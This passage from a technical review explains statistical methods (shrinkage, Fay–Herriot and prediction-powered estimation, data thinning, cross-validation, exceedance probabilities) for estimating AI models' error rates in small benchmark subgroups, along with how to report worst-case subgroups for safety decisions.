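The evaluator does not know θ_i, but (y_i − M)² is on average equal to (θ_i − M)² + σ_i². Replacing (θ_i − M)² with (y_i − M)² − σ_i² gives

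(1 − w)²(y_i − M)² + (2w − 1)σ_i².

SureMap applies a general version of this formula to each subgroup, multiplies the resulting error by n_i, and searches numerically for the variances that minimize the total. Since σ_i² appears in the formula, a bad value distorts the tuning as well as the weights. If σ_i² is too small, the formula understates the error from putting a high weight on the direct estimate. Pooling makes this distortion less likely.

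Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap on hospital predictions, on income predictions by the language model Llama 3 70B, and on speech recognition. It was clearly more accurate than the alternatives in the first two tests, especially for small subgroups. On speech recognition, it did about as well as a James–Stein estimator. Most of the benefit came from the common term and the single-feature terms. Adding terms for pairs of features made the estimates slightly worse in one test.

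The gains were larger when several customers evaluated the same model on their own data and shared their results. Each customer shared only its subgroup averages and sample sizes, and SureMap can use those from the other customers to set the prior mean. In a test that treated 50 US states and territories as customers, each with a tenth of its data, SureMap's mean absolute error was typically half that of the direct estimates. Estimates improved for 48 of the 50. Sharing helped even with only two customers.

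Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage makes subgroups look more alike than they are, which could make conclusions about fairness too optimistic. They recommend also reporting intervals, but their main comparisons measure only the accuracy of the estimates. In another test, on a heavy-tailed error measure, SureMap still did well but no longer beat earlier methods.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* also uses a pooled variance. It fits one regression with an indicator for every feature and every subgroup, and a lasso penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero. The sampling variances determine each subgroup's weight in the fit. In preliminary experiments, the pooled variance worked better than separate bootstrap variances, particularly on small datasets. This is the most direct comparison of variance estimates in these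 studies, but it is not part of the paper's main experiments. On hospital data with 32 subgroups, the method's intervals had close to their stated coverage and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. A simple empirical Bayes estimator with the same pooled variance was about as accurate.

### Using predictions to reduce the noise

Prediction-powered inference combines a few expensive grades with a cheap prediction for every item. Suppose a subgroup has N_i items, an automatic grader has scored all of them, and people have graded a random sample of n_i. The estimated error rate is

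(average automatic grade over all N_i items) + (average of human grade minus automatic grade over the n_i items).

For example, suppose the automatic grader fails 30 of a subgroup's 200 answers, a rate of 0.15. People grade 20 of the 200 and fail three. The automatic grader failed two of those three and passed the other 18. The correction adds 1/20, which raises the estimate to 0.20. The noise in this estimate comes only from differences between the human and automatic grades, which vary less than the grades themselves. The estimated standard error is 0.047, compared with 0.078 from the human grades alone.

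A more accurate automatic grader makes variance estimates of zero more common. If people agree with the grader on all 20 answers in a sample, every difference between the human and automatic grades is zero, and so is the estimated variance. This happens 36% of the time with a grader that is wrong on 5% of answers. Without the grader, 20 answers with a failure rate of 0.15 would all pass only 4% of the time. An evaluator who adopts a better grader may therefore need to stabilize the variance estimates more, even though the true variances are smaller.

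Bad predictions can make the estimate noisier than the direct one. If human and automatic grades have the same variance and correlation r, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − r) times that of the human grades, so the predictions help only if r is above 0.5. The evaluator can avoid this problem by multiplying the predictions by a slope estimated from the data. The best slope reduces the variance to 1 − r² times that of the human grades, so even weak predictions add no noise except from estimating the slope. Survey statisticians call this the generalized regression estimator.

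Subgroups can also share information about the automatic grader. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) use all the other tasks to learn how automatic scores relate to human ones. They then recalibrate the scores for the task of interest and correct the estimate with that task's own human grades. They prove that in large samples this improves on a tuned slope only if the relationship is curved. A straight-line recalibration only shifts and rescales the scores, which does not change their correlation with the human grades, and the variance depends only on that correlation.

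They used the method to test whether language models change their answers about an election when told about the user's background or politics. With few human grades, recalibration made the intervals substantially narrower. The method does not shrink the error rates towards each other, so each interval is meant to cover its own task's rate, not just to have the right coverage on average across tasks. This helps an evaluator who is concerned about one particular subgroup. But the coverage guarantee holds only for large samples, and each interval still relies on a variance estimated from that task's few human grades.

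Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, shrink each subgroup's prediction-powered estimate of the rate towards the average prediction for that subgroup. They choose the amount of shrinkage with a version of Stein's risk estimate that has an extra term, because the estimate and the value it moves towards depend on the same predictions. The February 2025 draft treats the variances as known, calls estimating them "a second-order concern", and uses sample estimates for real data.

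The method was tested on product reviews and galaxy images, not on evaluations of AI systems. With predictions from a language model fine-tuned on other reviews, the mean squared error for the average ratings of 200 products fell from 0.0243 for direct estimates to 0.0063 for prediction-powered ones and 0.0033 after shrinkage. Each product had roughly 40 to 180 labelled reviews, so using plug-in variances was fairly safe, but it would be riskier with ten labels per subgroup. For about a fifth of the products, the final estimate was no better than the direct one.

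### A Fay–Herriot model for prediction-powered estimates

Kawano and colleagues combine a tuned prediction-powered estimate with the Fay–Herriot model, a method they call prediction-powered smoothing. They estimate one slope from all subgroups together, calculate each subgroup's prediction-powered estimate, and use it in place of y_i. Predictions for individual items can reduce the sampling variance, and a subgroup's average prediction can serve as a feature in the regression, which gives a better value to shrink towards.

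An extension uses the benchmark's taxonomy, which groups related task types together. For task types within larger benchmarks, the model for the true rates becomes

θ_i = x_i′β + (effect of the benchmark) + (effect of the task type).

Each kind of effect has its own variance. If an AI system does worse on one benchmark than the features predict, the estimates for all its task types shift toward worse performance. The extension gives these between-group variances inverse-gamma priors, but it still treats the sampling variances as known.

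The sampling variance is (1 − n_i/N_i) times the sample variance of the grades, divided by n_i. Prediction-powered estimates instead use the sample variance of the differences between grades and scaled predictions. The factor 1 − n_i/N_i is included because the target is the average over the N_i items in the evaluation set. The resulting intervals would be too narrow for the error rate on new items.

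Their first dataset comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. It contains the results of Microsoft's phi-4 on 9,324 questions from five benchmarks, divided into 34 task types. The researchers drew 100 samples, each containing 10% of the questions, or about 27 per task type. They compared three predictors: the answers of a small model specialised in mathematics, the answers of a small general model, and the share of about 2,200 earlier models that got each question right. The next table gives the root mean squared error for each predictor, and the coverage of 95% intervals when the predictor was the earlier models' results.

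| Method | Mathematics model | General model | Earlier models' results | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 93.5% |
| Fay–Herriot, common mean | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 94.1% |
| Prediction-powered, no slope | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.074 | 94.3% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned slope | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 94.2% |
| Tuned, then smoothed to a common mean | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.072 | 94.3% |
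| Tuned, then smoothed with average prediction | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.061 | 94.4% |
| The same, with the taxonomy | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.059 | 94.2% |

Shrinkage towards a common mean alone reduced the squared error by only about 4%, while the full method with the best predictor reduced it by 47%. The earlier models' results were useful mainly because their averages showed which task types were hard. Across all questions, their correlation with phi-4's results was 0.61, which would reduce the variance by 37% if it held within every task type. The tuned slope reduced the squared error by 19%, presumably because part of that correlation reflects differences between task types, which cannot reduce the noise within one.

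The two small models had nearly the same correlation with phi-4's answers on single questions (0.31 and 0.33), but the general model's subgroup averages were much more useful for predicting phi-4's. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and poorly on following instructions, so its averages were a misleading guide to phi-4's, though the taxonomy corrected much of this. An evaluator choosing between two automatic graders should therefore compare how well they predict both subgroup averages and single grades.

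These results suggest that better variance estimates would reduce the error only slightly, at least on average. If the model holds, shrinkage multiplies the squared error by the typical weight on the direct estimate. The 4% reduction from shrinking toward a common mean suggests a weight of about 0.96, which a wrong variance would hardly change. Smoothing with the earlier models' averages reduced the squared error of the prediction-powered estimates by a third, which suggests a weight of about two thirds. At that weight, with 27 results per subgroup, the Wang–Fuller term for normal data implies that knowing the variances exactly would reduce the error by only about 2%.

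The dataset also suits plug-in variances. A root mean squared error of 0.082 with about 27 answers implies an average variance of about 0.2 per answer, close to the maximum of 0.25 for pass/fail results. Phi-4 must therefore have made many mistakes on most task types, so few samples were all correct or all incorrect.

When a sample contained only one kind of result for a task type, the researchers left that type out of the accuracy and coverage figures for every method. This excluded an average of 0.6 of the 34 task types per sample. They had already removed one task type on which phi-4 answered every question correctly, so a direct interval of zero width is certain to miss in the remaining types. Counting those misses would lower the direct estimate's coverage from 93.5% to about 92%. The effect is small here, but a safety benchmark could have many such subgroups, and the choice of variance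 matters most for them.

### Satisfaction ratings with a cheap judge

Kawano and colleagues' second dataset is PRISM, in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. The subgroups are the 63 combinations of a model and one of three conversation types. A 10% sample gives about 108 ratings per subgroup. A small language model, GPT-5 nano, predicted every rating for about six dollars in total. Its predictions correlated at only 0.40 with individual ratings but at 0.93 with subgroup averages.

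The researchers also used three predictors for each response: its length, whether it answered the opening prompt, and whether the user had chosen it over the alternatives. The next table gives errors in points on the rating scale, with each subgroup weighted by its share of the responses.

| Method | Predictors | Root mean squared error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | None | 2.51 | 95.0% |
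| Prediction-powered | Judge | 2.42 | 95.0% |
| Prediction-powered | Judge and response facts | 2.15 | 94.9% |
| Smoothed | Judge | 2.25 | 94.5% |
| Smoothed | Judge and response facts | 1.53 | 94.3% |
| Smoothed with taxonomy | Judge | 1.94 | 96.4% |
| Smoothed with taxonomy | Judge and response facts | 1.72 | 96.4% |

The best method reduced the error by 39%, and its intervals had close to their stated coverage. In one sample, it cut the average interval width from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of subgroups with the noisiest direct estimates. The taxonomy improved the estimates when the judge was the only predictor but made them worse when the response facts were included. The best model therefore depends on the data, and Kawano and colleagues propose using a cross-validation score to choose it.

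Much of the improvement may depend on knowing which responses people chose, because those choices are unusually informative about the ratings. Chosen responses had an average rating of 81.7, compared with 54.1 for the others. The gain would probably be smaller for a company whose logs don't record such choices.

Ratings by the same person are probably correlated, but this does not invalidate the intervals, because the researchers sampled responses at random from a fixed set and estimated the average for that set. To estimate the average for new users, an evaluator would have to treat each person as a cluster.

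These results depend on random sampling. In a separate test, Kawano and colleagues sampled rejected responses about twice as often as chosen ones, then analysed the data as if the sample were random. The estimates stayed biased as the sample grew, and coverage fell well below 95%. Prediction-powered estimates have the same weakness, because their correction comes from the same biased sample. A better model of the sampling variance would not help, because the error is bias rather than noise.

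### The missing comparison

These studies cannot show which treatment of the variances works best, because they also differ in their data, predictors and ways of estimating τ². A fair test would take one fully graded dataset, draw many small samples from it, and change only the sampling variance. For each sample, the evaluator would calculate the subgroup estimates with

- a separate plug-in variance for each subgroup,
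- a pooled variance divided by n_i,
- a binomial model, if the results are pass/fail,
- a joint model with an inverse-gamma prior on the variances, and
- the exact sampling variances, calculated from the full dataset.

The leaderboard data would suit the pass/fail test, and PRISM would suit the graded one. Kawano and colleagues have published their code and the processed leaderboard data, and PRISM is also public, so the comparison would need no new grading. The samples should be much smaller than those Kawano and colleagues used, with perhaps 5, 8, 15 and 30 results per subgroup. Eight ratings in each PRISM subgroup would total 504. Based on the earlier calculations, squared error could fall by up to about 7% with eight normally distributed results per subgroup, which is large enough to detect if every method uses the same samples.

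The pass/fail test should also include a model that rarely fails, because phi-4 makes mistakes too often to show the worst effects of plug-in variances. Subgroups with no failures in their sample must stay in the results. The evaluator would need a rule for any method that cannot handle a variance of zero, and should report how often the rule applied.

High coverage in easy subgroups can offset low coverage in hard ones, so average coverage is not enough. The estimated coverage of a single subgroup's 95% interval has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 100 samples and half a point with 2,000. The larger sample is precise enough to compare the methods on the worst subgroups.

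For graded scores, the improvement from replacing plug-in variances with exact ones is a rough upper limit on what a joint model can gain. If that improvement is small on a dataset, a joint model is unlikely to help much there. The limit is not reliable for pass/fail results, because a binomial model also uses the link between rate and variance.

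## Checking the model and reporting the worst subgroups

A shrinkage model can be accurate on average but badly wrong about the subgroup that matters most. Four simple checks detect most gross errors in the fit, and two methods from 2026 estimate the shrinkage model's accuracy without knowing the true error rates. A safety decision about a single subgroup also requires the probability that its error rate exceeds a stated limit.

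### Four checks on the fit

The evaluator can begin by plotting the variance of a single result, n_is_i², against n_i, with the shrunk values beside the raw ones. The raw values should scatter most where n_i is small. With eight normal results per subgroup and equal true variances, 90% of them should lie between 0.31 and 2.01 times the pooled value. If many more than one in ten fall outside that range, the true variances differ and a single pooled variance is too simple. The shrunk values should show no unexplained trend with sample size, since a rise with n_i suggests that the prior is pulling large and small subgroups towards the same sampling variance. A shrunk variance far above the raw one should also be checked. For the eight grades averaging 0.80, for example, the joint model raised the variance from 0.002 to 0.034.

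The next check is to simulate new benchmarks from the fitted model and count the subgroups without failures. Under the Beta(3.5, 31.5) prior used for subgroups A, B and C, a subgroup with ten tests has no failures 39% of the time. A benchmark with a hundred such subgroups should therefore have about 39 without failures, and between 30 and 49 in most simulations. If the real benchmark has 60, the prior puts too little probability near zero. The normal model does worse on this check because 17% of the error rates it simulates are negative. The evaluator should also record the worst result in each simulation. Only about 11% of these benchmarks should include a subgroup with six or more failures in ten tests, so finding two in the real benchmark is strong evidence that the prior's upper tail is too thin.

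The evaluator should then refit the model with other priors for the variances, including τ², and see whether the list of worrying subgroups changes. A single constant in a prior can greatly affect the estimates. In *Robust Bayesian small area estimation*, Ghosh, Myung and Moura (2018) estimated average household income in 140 Brazilian districts whose true means were known. They tried 11 values for a constant in the prior on the spread of the districts' true means around the regression line. The mean squared error stayed between 2.7 and 3.4 for values from 0.5 to 100, but it was 57 at 0.0001, which seems like a safe choice when little is known about the spread.

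Finally, the evaluator can test the model by treating large subgroups as if they were small. If a subgroup has 400 results, its error rate is nearly known. The evaluator draws ten of them at random, refits the whole model without the other 390, and checks whether the new interval contains the rate from all 400. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the estimate's error and the interval's coverage for that subgroup, which an average over subgroups cannot show. When results come from templates, the evaluator should draw whole templates. The main weakness is that large subgroups may differ from small ones, for instance because common tasks are easier.

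### Data thinning

An evaluator who has only a table of error rates and sampling variances can still create separate data for fitting and testing. Kawano, Parker and Li (2026), in *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*, study a method that splits each direct estimate into two independent parts:

1. Choose the share ε of the information to use for fitting, such as 0.6.
2. For each subgroup, draw a training part from a normal distribution with mean εy_i and variance ε(1 − ε)σ_i². The test part is y_i minus the training part.
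3. Divide the training part by ε and the test part by 1 − ε. Both are now unbiased estimates of θ_i, with variances σ_i²/ε and σ_i²/(1 − ε).
4. Fit each candidate model to the training estimates.
5. Square the difference between each fitted value and the test estimate, subtract σ_i²/(1 − ε), and average over subgroups.

Subgroup A, for example, has a rate of 0.20 and a sampling variance of 0.000875. With ε = 0.6, the training part has mean 0.12 and standard deviation 0.0145. If the training part is drawn as 0.13, the test part is 0.07, so the training estimate is 0.13/0.6 = 0.217 and the test estimate is 0.07/0.4 = 0.175. The subtraction in step 5 removes the test estimate's noise.

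The score is an unbiased estimate of the error the model would have with only a share ε of the information. It tends to penalise complex models, which need more data. A larger ε reduces that penalty but makes the test estimate noisier. Kawano, Parker and Li recommend setting ε between 0.5 and 0.7 and averaging the score over about five random splits.

One test of thinning used employment rates in 281 Californian areas to see how well it chose the number of spatial features for a Fay–Herriot model. The best number was 15. Across three sample sizes, thinning's choices had a root mean square error of 7.2 features, compared with 8.3 and 10.6 for two standard information criteria, DIC and WAIC, and 7.6 for a simulation method that treats the direct estimates as the truth. Thinning was clearly best only at the middle sample size. The information criteria did better with the smallest samples and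 the simulation method did better with the largest, so the case for thinning is that it did not do badly at any of the three sizes.

Thinning assumes that the sampling variances are known. If the evaluator uses s_i² when the true variance is σ_i², the two parts have covariance ε(1 − ε)(σ_i² − s_i²). For a candidate that puts weight w on the direct estimate, it follows that the expected score shifts by

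(1 − 2w)(σ_i² − s_i²).

Thinning with plug-in variances cannot be used to detect bad plug-in variances, because candidates with a high weight look better than they are when s_i² is too small. In the extreme case, subgroup C, the plug-in variance is zero, so the training and test estimates are both exactly zero. The plug-in method then gets a perfect score, and any method that raises C's estimate gets a worse one.

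### Cross-validation within subgroups

Evaluators usually have the individual results and can split those instead. Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, divide each area's sample at random into K parts, or folds. For each fold in turn, they fit the candidates to the remaining data and compare the fitted values with the direct estimates from the fold left out. The average squared difference is a naive score, which they correct in two ways:

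- They subtract the variance of the held-out direct estimates across folds, because those estimates are noisy.
- They add twice the covariance across folds between the held-out estimates and the fitted values, because a high held-out fold leaves a low training set.

One error remains. If a subgroup happened to do badly in the whole sample, it tends to do badly in every fold, and the score favours candidates that follow this bad luck. Dong and Li calculate a bound on the resulting bias in a comparison of two candidates,

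2√(2 Var(y_i) [Var(candidate 1) + Var(candidate 2)]),

and average it over subgroups. If the scores differ by less than this, they call the comparison inconclusive.

The bound is safe but very wide. When the direct estimate is compared with a Fay–Herriot estimate, the bound is at least 2.8σ_i², while shrinkage can reduce the expected squared error by at most σ_i². Adding subgroups does not narrow the bound, because it is an average rather than a standard error. The method can therefore reject a model with a large bias but can hardly ever show that sensible shrinkage is worthwhile. In 50 simulated surveys of literacy in Zambia's ten provinces, it always rejected a model that shrank far too much but never separated a Fay–Herriot model from a beta-binomial one.

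Kawano and colleagues estimate the remaining bias instead of bounding it. They subtract σ_i² from the score and add twice the covariance between the direct estimate and the candidate's estimate. This covariance is σ_i² when the candidate is the direct estimate itself, and approximately w_iσ_i² when it is a Fay–Herriot estimate.

A test of the score on the PRISM satisfaction ratings used seven candidate estimators and 100 samples. The best candidate had a root mean squared error of 1.53 points.

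| Validation method | Error of the chosen estimator | Reported error divided by true error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected cross-validation | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| Naive cross-validation | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| Two samples, split 50/50 | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| Two samples, split 80/20 | 1.68 | 3.54 |

In this test, the correction made the reported error nearly right but did not improve the choice of estimator. Dong and Li's bound left every pair of candidates undecided. The test was easy, with about 108 ratings per subgroup and a clear winner, so it provides little evidence about subgroups with ten results.

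At that size, the correction depends heavily on the variance. With five folds, every held-out rate for subgroup C is zero. If the evaluator uses the averaged variance of 0.00875, the direct estimate of zero scores 0.0088 and the Fay–Herriot estimate scores 0.0018, so shrinkage correctly comes out better. If the evaluator uses the plug-in variance of zero, the scores are 0 and 0.0066, and the direct estimate looks better instead. The variance in the correction should therefore come from a pooled or binomial formula, regardless of which estimators are being compared.

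Checking a model by leaving out whole subgroups is a common shortcut, but it can lead to choosing the wrong model. It tests how well a model predicts a subgroup with no results, whereas shrinkage is meant to combine a subgroup's results with those of the others. A model that ignores each subgroup's own data predicts almost as well when those data are removed. In Dong and Li's province simulations, the over-shrunk model scored better on this check in all 50 surveys.

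Scores for individual subgroups can be more useful than their average. On the real Zambian survey, the overall comparison of the beta-binomial and Fay–Herriot models was inconclusive. But the Fay–Herriot model was clearly better in Lusaka and Copperbelt, the two provinces with the highest literacy, because the beta-binomial model had pulled their estimates too far towards the mean.

### Good coverage on average

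A set of 95% intervals has the right average coverage if 95% of them contain their subgroup's true rate. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2020) defines this property with the true rates held fixed, so the rates need not follow any prior. But correct average coverage still allows some subgroups to have much lower coverage than others. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (2022) explains that a shrunken interval contains the true rate too often when that rate is near the average, because shrinkage introduces little bias there.

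The next table shows this for a subgroup with ten tests, using 95% intervals from the Beta(3.5, 31.5) prior.

| True error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% |
| 0.10 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.15 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.25 | 47% |
| 0.30 | 15% |

Under this prior, fewer than one subgroup in a hundred has a true error rate above 0.25, so the poor coverage there hardly affects average coverage. But a safety evaluation is meant to find those subgroups.

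Better estimates of τ² do not solve this problem. Sen and colleagues derive priors for τ² that give Bayesian and empirical Bayes intervals nearly the same coverage, but that coverage is still an average over true means drawn from the model.

Intervals that ignore the prior avoid the problem but are wide. With ten tests, the Wilson interval covers a true rate of 0.30 about 92% of the time, but for B's three failures it runs from 0.11 to 0.60. For normal data, *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* (2018) uses the other areas to shorten each interval while keeping the same coverage for every area. These intervals were wider than empirical Bayes ones when τ² was small and about as wide when it was large. An evaluator who must make a claim about one named subgroup should use either this kind of interval or one that ignores the prior.

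### Does shrinkage hide dangerous subgroups?

Critics of shrinkage object that it can make a dangerous subgroup look ordinary. Medicare's public ratings of American hospitals provide an example. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015) found that the rating model removed almost all differences in mortality between hospitals with few patients. The model also estimated that their average mortality was no higher than that of larger hospitals, although other research generally finds higher risk-adjusted mortality at small hospitals. Each small hospital's own record had little influence on its estimate because it had so few patients, and the model shrank that estimate toward an average that did not depend on hospital size.

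An AI benchmark could have the same fault if rare task types are both harder and less tested. Suppose subgroups with ten tests each have an average error rate of 0.20, but the model shrinks their estimates towards 0.10 and gives their own results a weight of only 0.22. Their average estimate is then about 0.12. The model can avoid most of this bias if it includes sample size, or whatever makes the tasks rare, as a feature.

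The usual reply is that the highest raw rate is mostly luck. If a hundred subgroups all have a true rate of 0.10 and ten tests each, there is a 72% chance that the worst raw rate is 0.40 or higher. An evaluator who investigates the subgroups with the highest raw rates will therefore often find nothing unusual. Shrinkage corrects for this selection if the prior is right. Once the model has accounted for B's three failures, B's position at the top of the table gives no further information about its true rate.

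The objection and the reply partly concern different quantities. With a hundred subgroups, ten tests each and τ² = 0.0025, the normal approximation gives these averages:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Highest raw rate | 0.37 |
| Highest true rate | 0.23 |
| Highest shrunk estimate | 0.16 |

The subgroup with a raw rate of 0.37 has a much lower true rate. Its shrunk estimate is right on average for that subgroup, but underestimates the highest true rate among all the subgroups. This is because shrunk estimates minimise total squared error, which makes them vary less than the true rates. Fogliato and colleagues warn against minimising average error when only some subgroups are of interest.

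The evaluator can estimate the worst rate directly by recording the largest θ_i in each round of the Gibbs sampler, or in each joint draw from the beta posteriors, and averaging these maxima. If the model is right, this estimate averages 0.23 over repeated benchmarks. The estimate does not identify which subgroup is the worst.

The reply therefore holds for a named subgroup when true rates vary modestly and the model includes what distinguishes small subgroups from large ones. If a few subgroups are far worse than the prior allows, or if small subgroups are systematically worse, the objection is right.

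### Subgroup B and a limit of 0.20

Suppose a developer will not release a system if any subgroup fails more than 20% of the time. B failed three of ten tests. Its raw rate of 0.30 is over the limit and its shrunk rate of 0.144 is under it, but neither figure shows how likely B is to break the limit. The posterior distribution does:

P(θ_B > 0.20) = 14% under Beta(6.5, 38.5).

(The resemblance to 0.144 is a coincidence.) The result is an exceedance probability. It was 4% before any tests, so three failures have made a breach more than three times as likely. For models without a closed formula, *Multi-Scale Multivariate Models for Small Area Health Survey Data* calculates the exceedance probability as the share of posterior draws above the limit.

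Is 14% enough to act on? *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies* uses the rule that an area counts as high-risk if its exceedance probability is above a cutoff c. The cutoff should reflect the costs of the two possible mistakes. If missing a bad subgroup costs L times as much as investigating a good one, flagging B reduces the expected cost when

0.14 × L > 0.86, or L > 6.

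A developer should flag B if they consider a missed danger ten times as bad as a false alarm, but not if they consider the two equally bad. The ten-to-one ratio seems more reasonable for a serious safety risk.

Running more tests may be better than risking either mistake. If the evaluator runs another 40 on B and 12 fail, the expected number at a true rate of 0.30, the exceedance probability rises to 64%. It falls to 3% if four fail, the expected number at a true rate of 0.10.

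A larger sampling variance makes B look safer. If its ten tests came from related prompts with a design effect of 3, they would count as one failure in 3.3 tests, and the exceedance probability would be 7%. An untested subgroup would have the prior's exceedance probability, 4%. A low probability can therefore reflect either good results or too little data, and the reader needs the number of tests to tell which.

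### Heavier tails for the true rates

All of these probabilities depend on the prior's upper tail. With a normal prior, shrinkage moves an estimate in proportion to its distance from the regression line, however large that distance is. Ghosh and colleagues replace the normal distribution of true means with Student's t, whose heavier tails allow for an occasional extreme subgroup. They also treat the sampling variances as unknown.

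The eight graded answers that averaged 0.80 show the effect. The regression value is 0.20. The normal prior has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the t prior has 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.05. The table gives the estimate for two fixed sampling variances and for the joint model with s_i² = 0.002.

| Prior for true rates | Variance fixed at 0.010 | Variance fixed at 0.034 | Variance estimated jointly |
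|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Student's t | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.77 |

With a normal prior, the joint model treated this average as noise because the variance prior had the heavier tail. With the t prior, the prior on the true rate has the heavier tail. At large distances, the probability of an unusual true rate falls as the distance to the power −4, while the probability of a large sampling variance falls as the distance to the power −(n_i + 2a), here −12. The posterior therefore favors a high true error rate over noise as the explanation.

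A larger sampling variance weakens this protection, as the middle column shows. An evaluator should therefore not take variances from a joint model with a normal prior and use them in a t model, because the first model may already have inflated the bad subgroup's variance to account for its extreme error rate.

Ghosh and colleagues simulated 30 areas with seven results each. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated means.

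| Distribution of true means | t model | Joint model, normal prior | Plug-in Fay–Herriot | Flat variance prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t, 2 degrees of freedom | 1.62 | 7.57 | 1.92 | 9.06 |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.39 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 2.17 |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.51 |
| Normal, standard deviation 5 | 2.90 | 2.56 | 2.60 | 2.74 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 3.01 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.87 |

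With the heaviest tails, the joint model with a normal prior had four times the squared error of the plug-in method it is meant to improve on. Its mean absolute error was only 7% higher, so the excess squared error came from a few areas with very large errors, as one would expect if the model had shrunk extreme true means as if they were noise. When the true means were normal, the t model's error was 13% and 8% higher than the joint model's. Those means were so spread out that shrinkage could help little, so it remains unclear how much worse the t model would do in a more typical benchmark.

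On the Brazilian incomes, where the true means were visibly not normally distributed, the t model with the best constant had an error of 2.75, compared with 3.20 for the joint model with a normal prior and 4.48 for the plug-in method. Ghosh and colleagues could compare the constants only because they knew the true means. An evaluator, who doesn't know them, should expect the t model to have a smaller advantage.

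For pass/fail tests, a mixture of two beta distributions has a similar effect. Suppose 95% of subgroups follow Beta(3.5, 31.5), while the other 5% are broken and equally likely to have any error rate. B's estimate rises only from 0.144 to 0.157, and its exceedance probability from 14% to 19%. But for a subgroup that failed six of ten tests, the estimate rises from 0.21 to 0.52. Under this mixture, three failures still probably reflect mostly bad luck, while six suggest that the subgroup is broken. The 5% share is hard to estimate from a benchmark with few subgroups, so the evaluator should try several values.

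### What to report

The main table should let readers see both the evidence and the effect of the model. For the running example it could look like this, with a row for a subgroup that nobody has tested:

| Subgroup | Failures | Raw rate | Shrunk rate | 95% interval | Chance of exceeding 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 100 | 0.200 | 0.174 | 0.12 to 0.24 | 21% |
| B | 3 of 10 | 0.300 | 0.144 | 0.06 to 0.26 | 14% |
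| C | 0 of 10 | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.02 to 0.17 | 1% |
| Untested | None | – | 0.100 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 4% |

If results share prompts or templates, the table also needs the number of clusters.

The accompanying text should state whether the sampling variances came from the binomial formula, a pooled value, a fitted function or a joint model. It should give the priors, the estimate of τ² and the regression features, and show how the exceedance probabilities change under a heavier-tailed prior. It should also state that the intervals have 95% coverage only on average over subgroups. The evaluator should choose the limit and the cutoff before seeing the results, since otherwise it is easy to pick values that avoid flagging an inconvenient subgroup.

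The report should also list the subgroups that need more tests, which are those where a realistic number of new results could move the exceedance probability across the cutoff. A and B both have exceedance probabilities above a 10% cutoff. B should be tested first, because 40 more tests would give it five times as much data but increase A's by less than half. The list should also include any subgroup with a high raw rate and a low shrunk rate, whatever its exceedance probability, because its estimate depends mainly on the prior. Untested subgroups should be listed too if a failure there would be serious.
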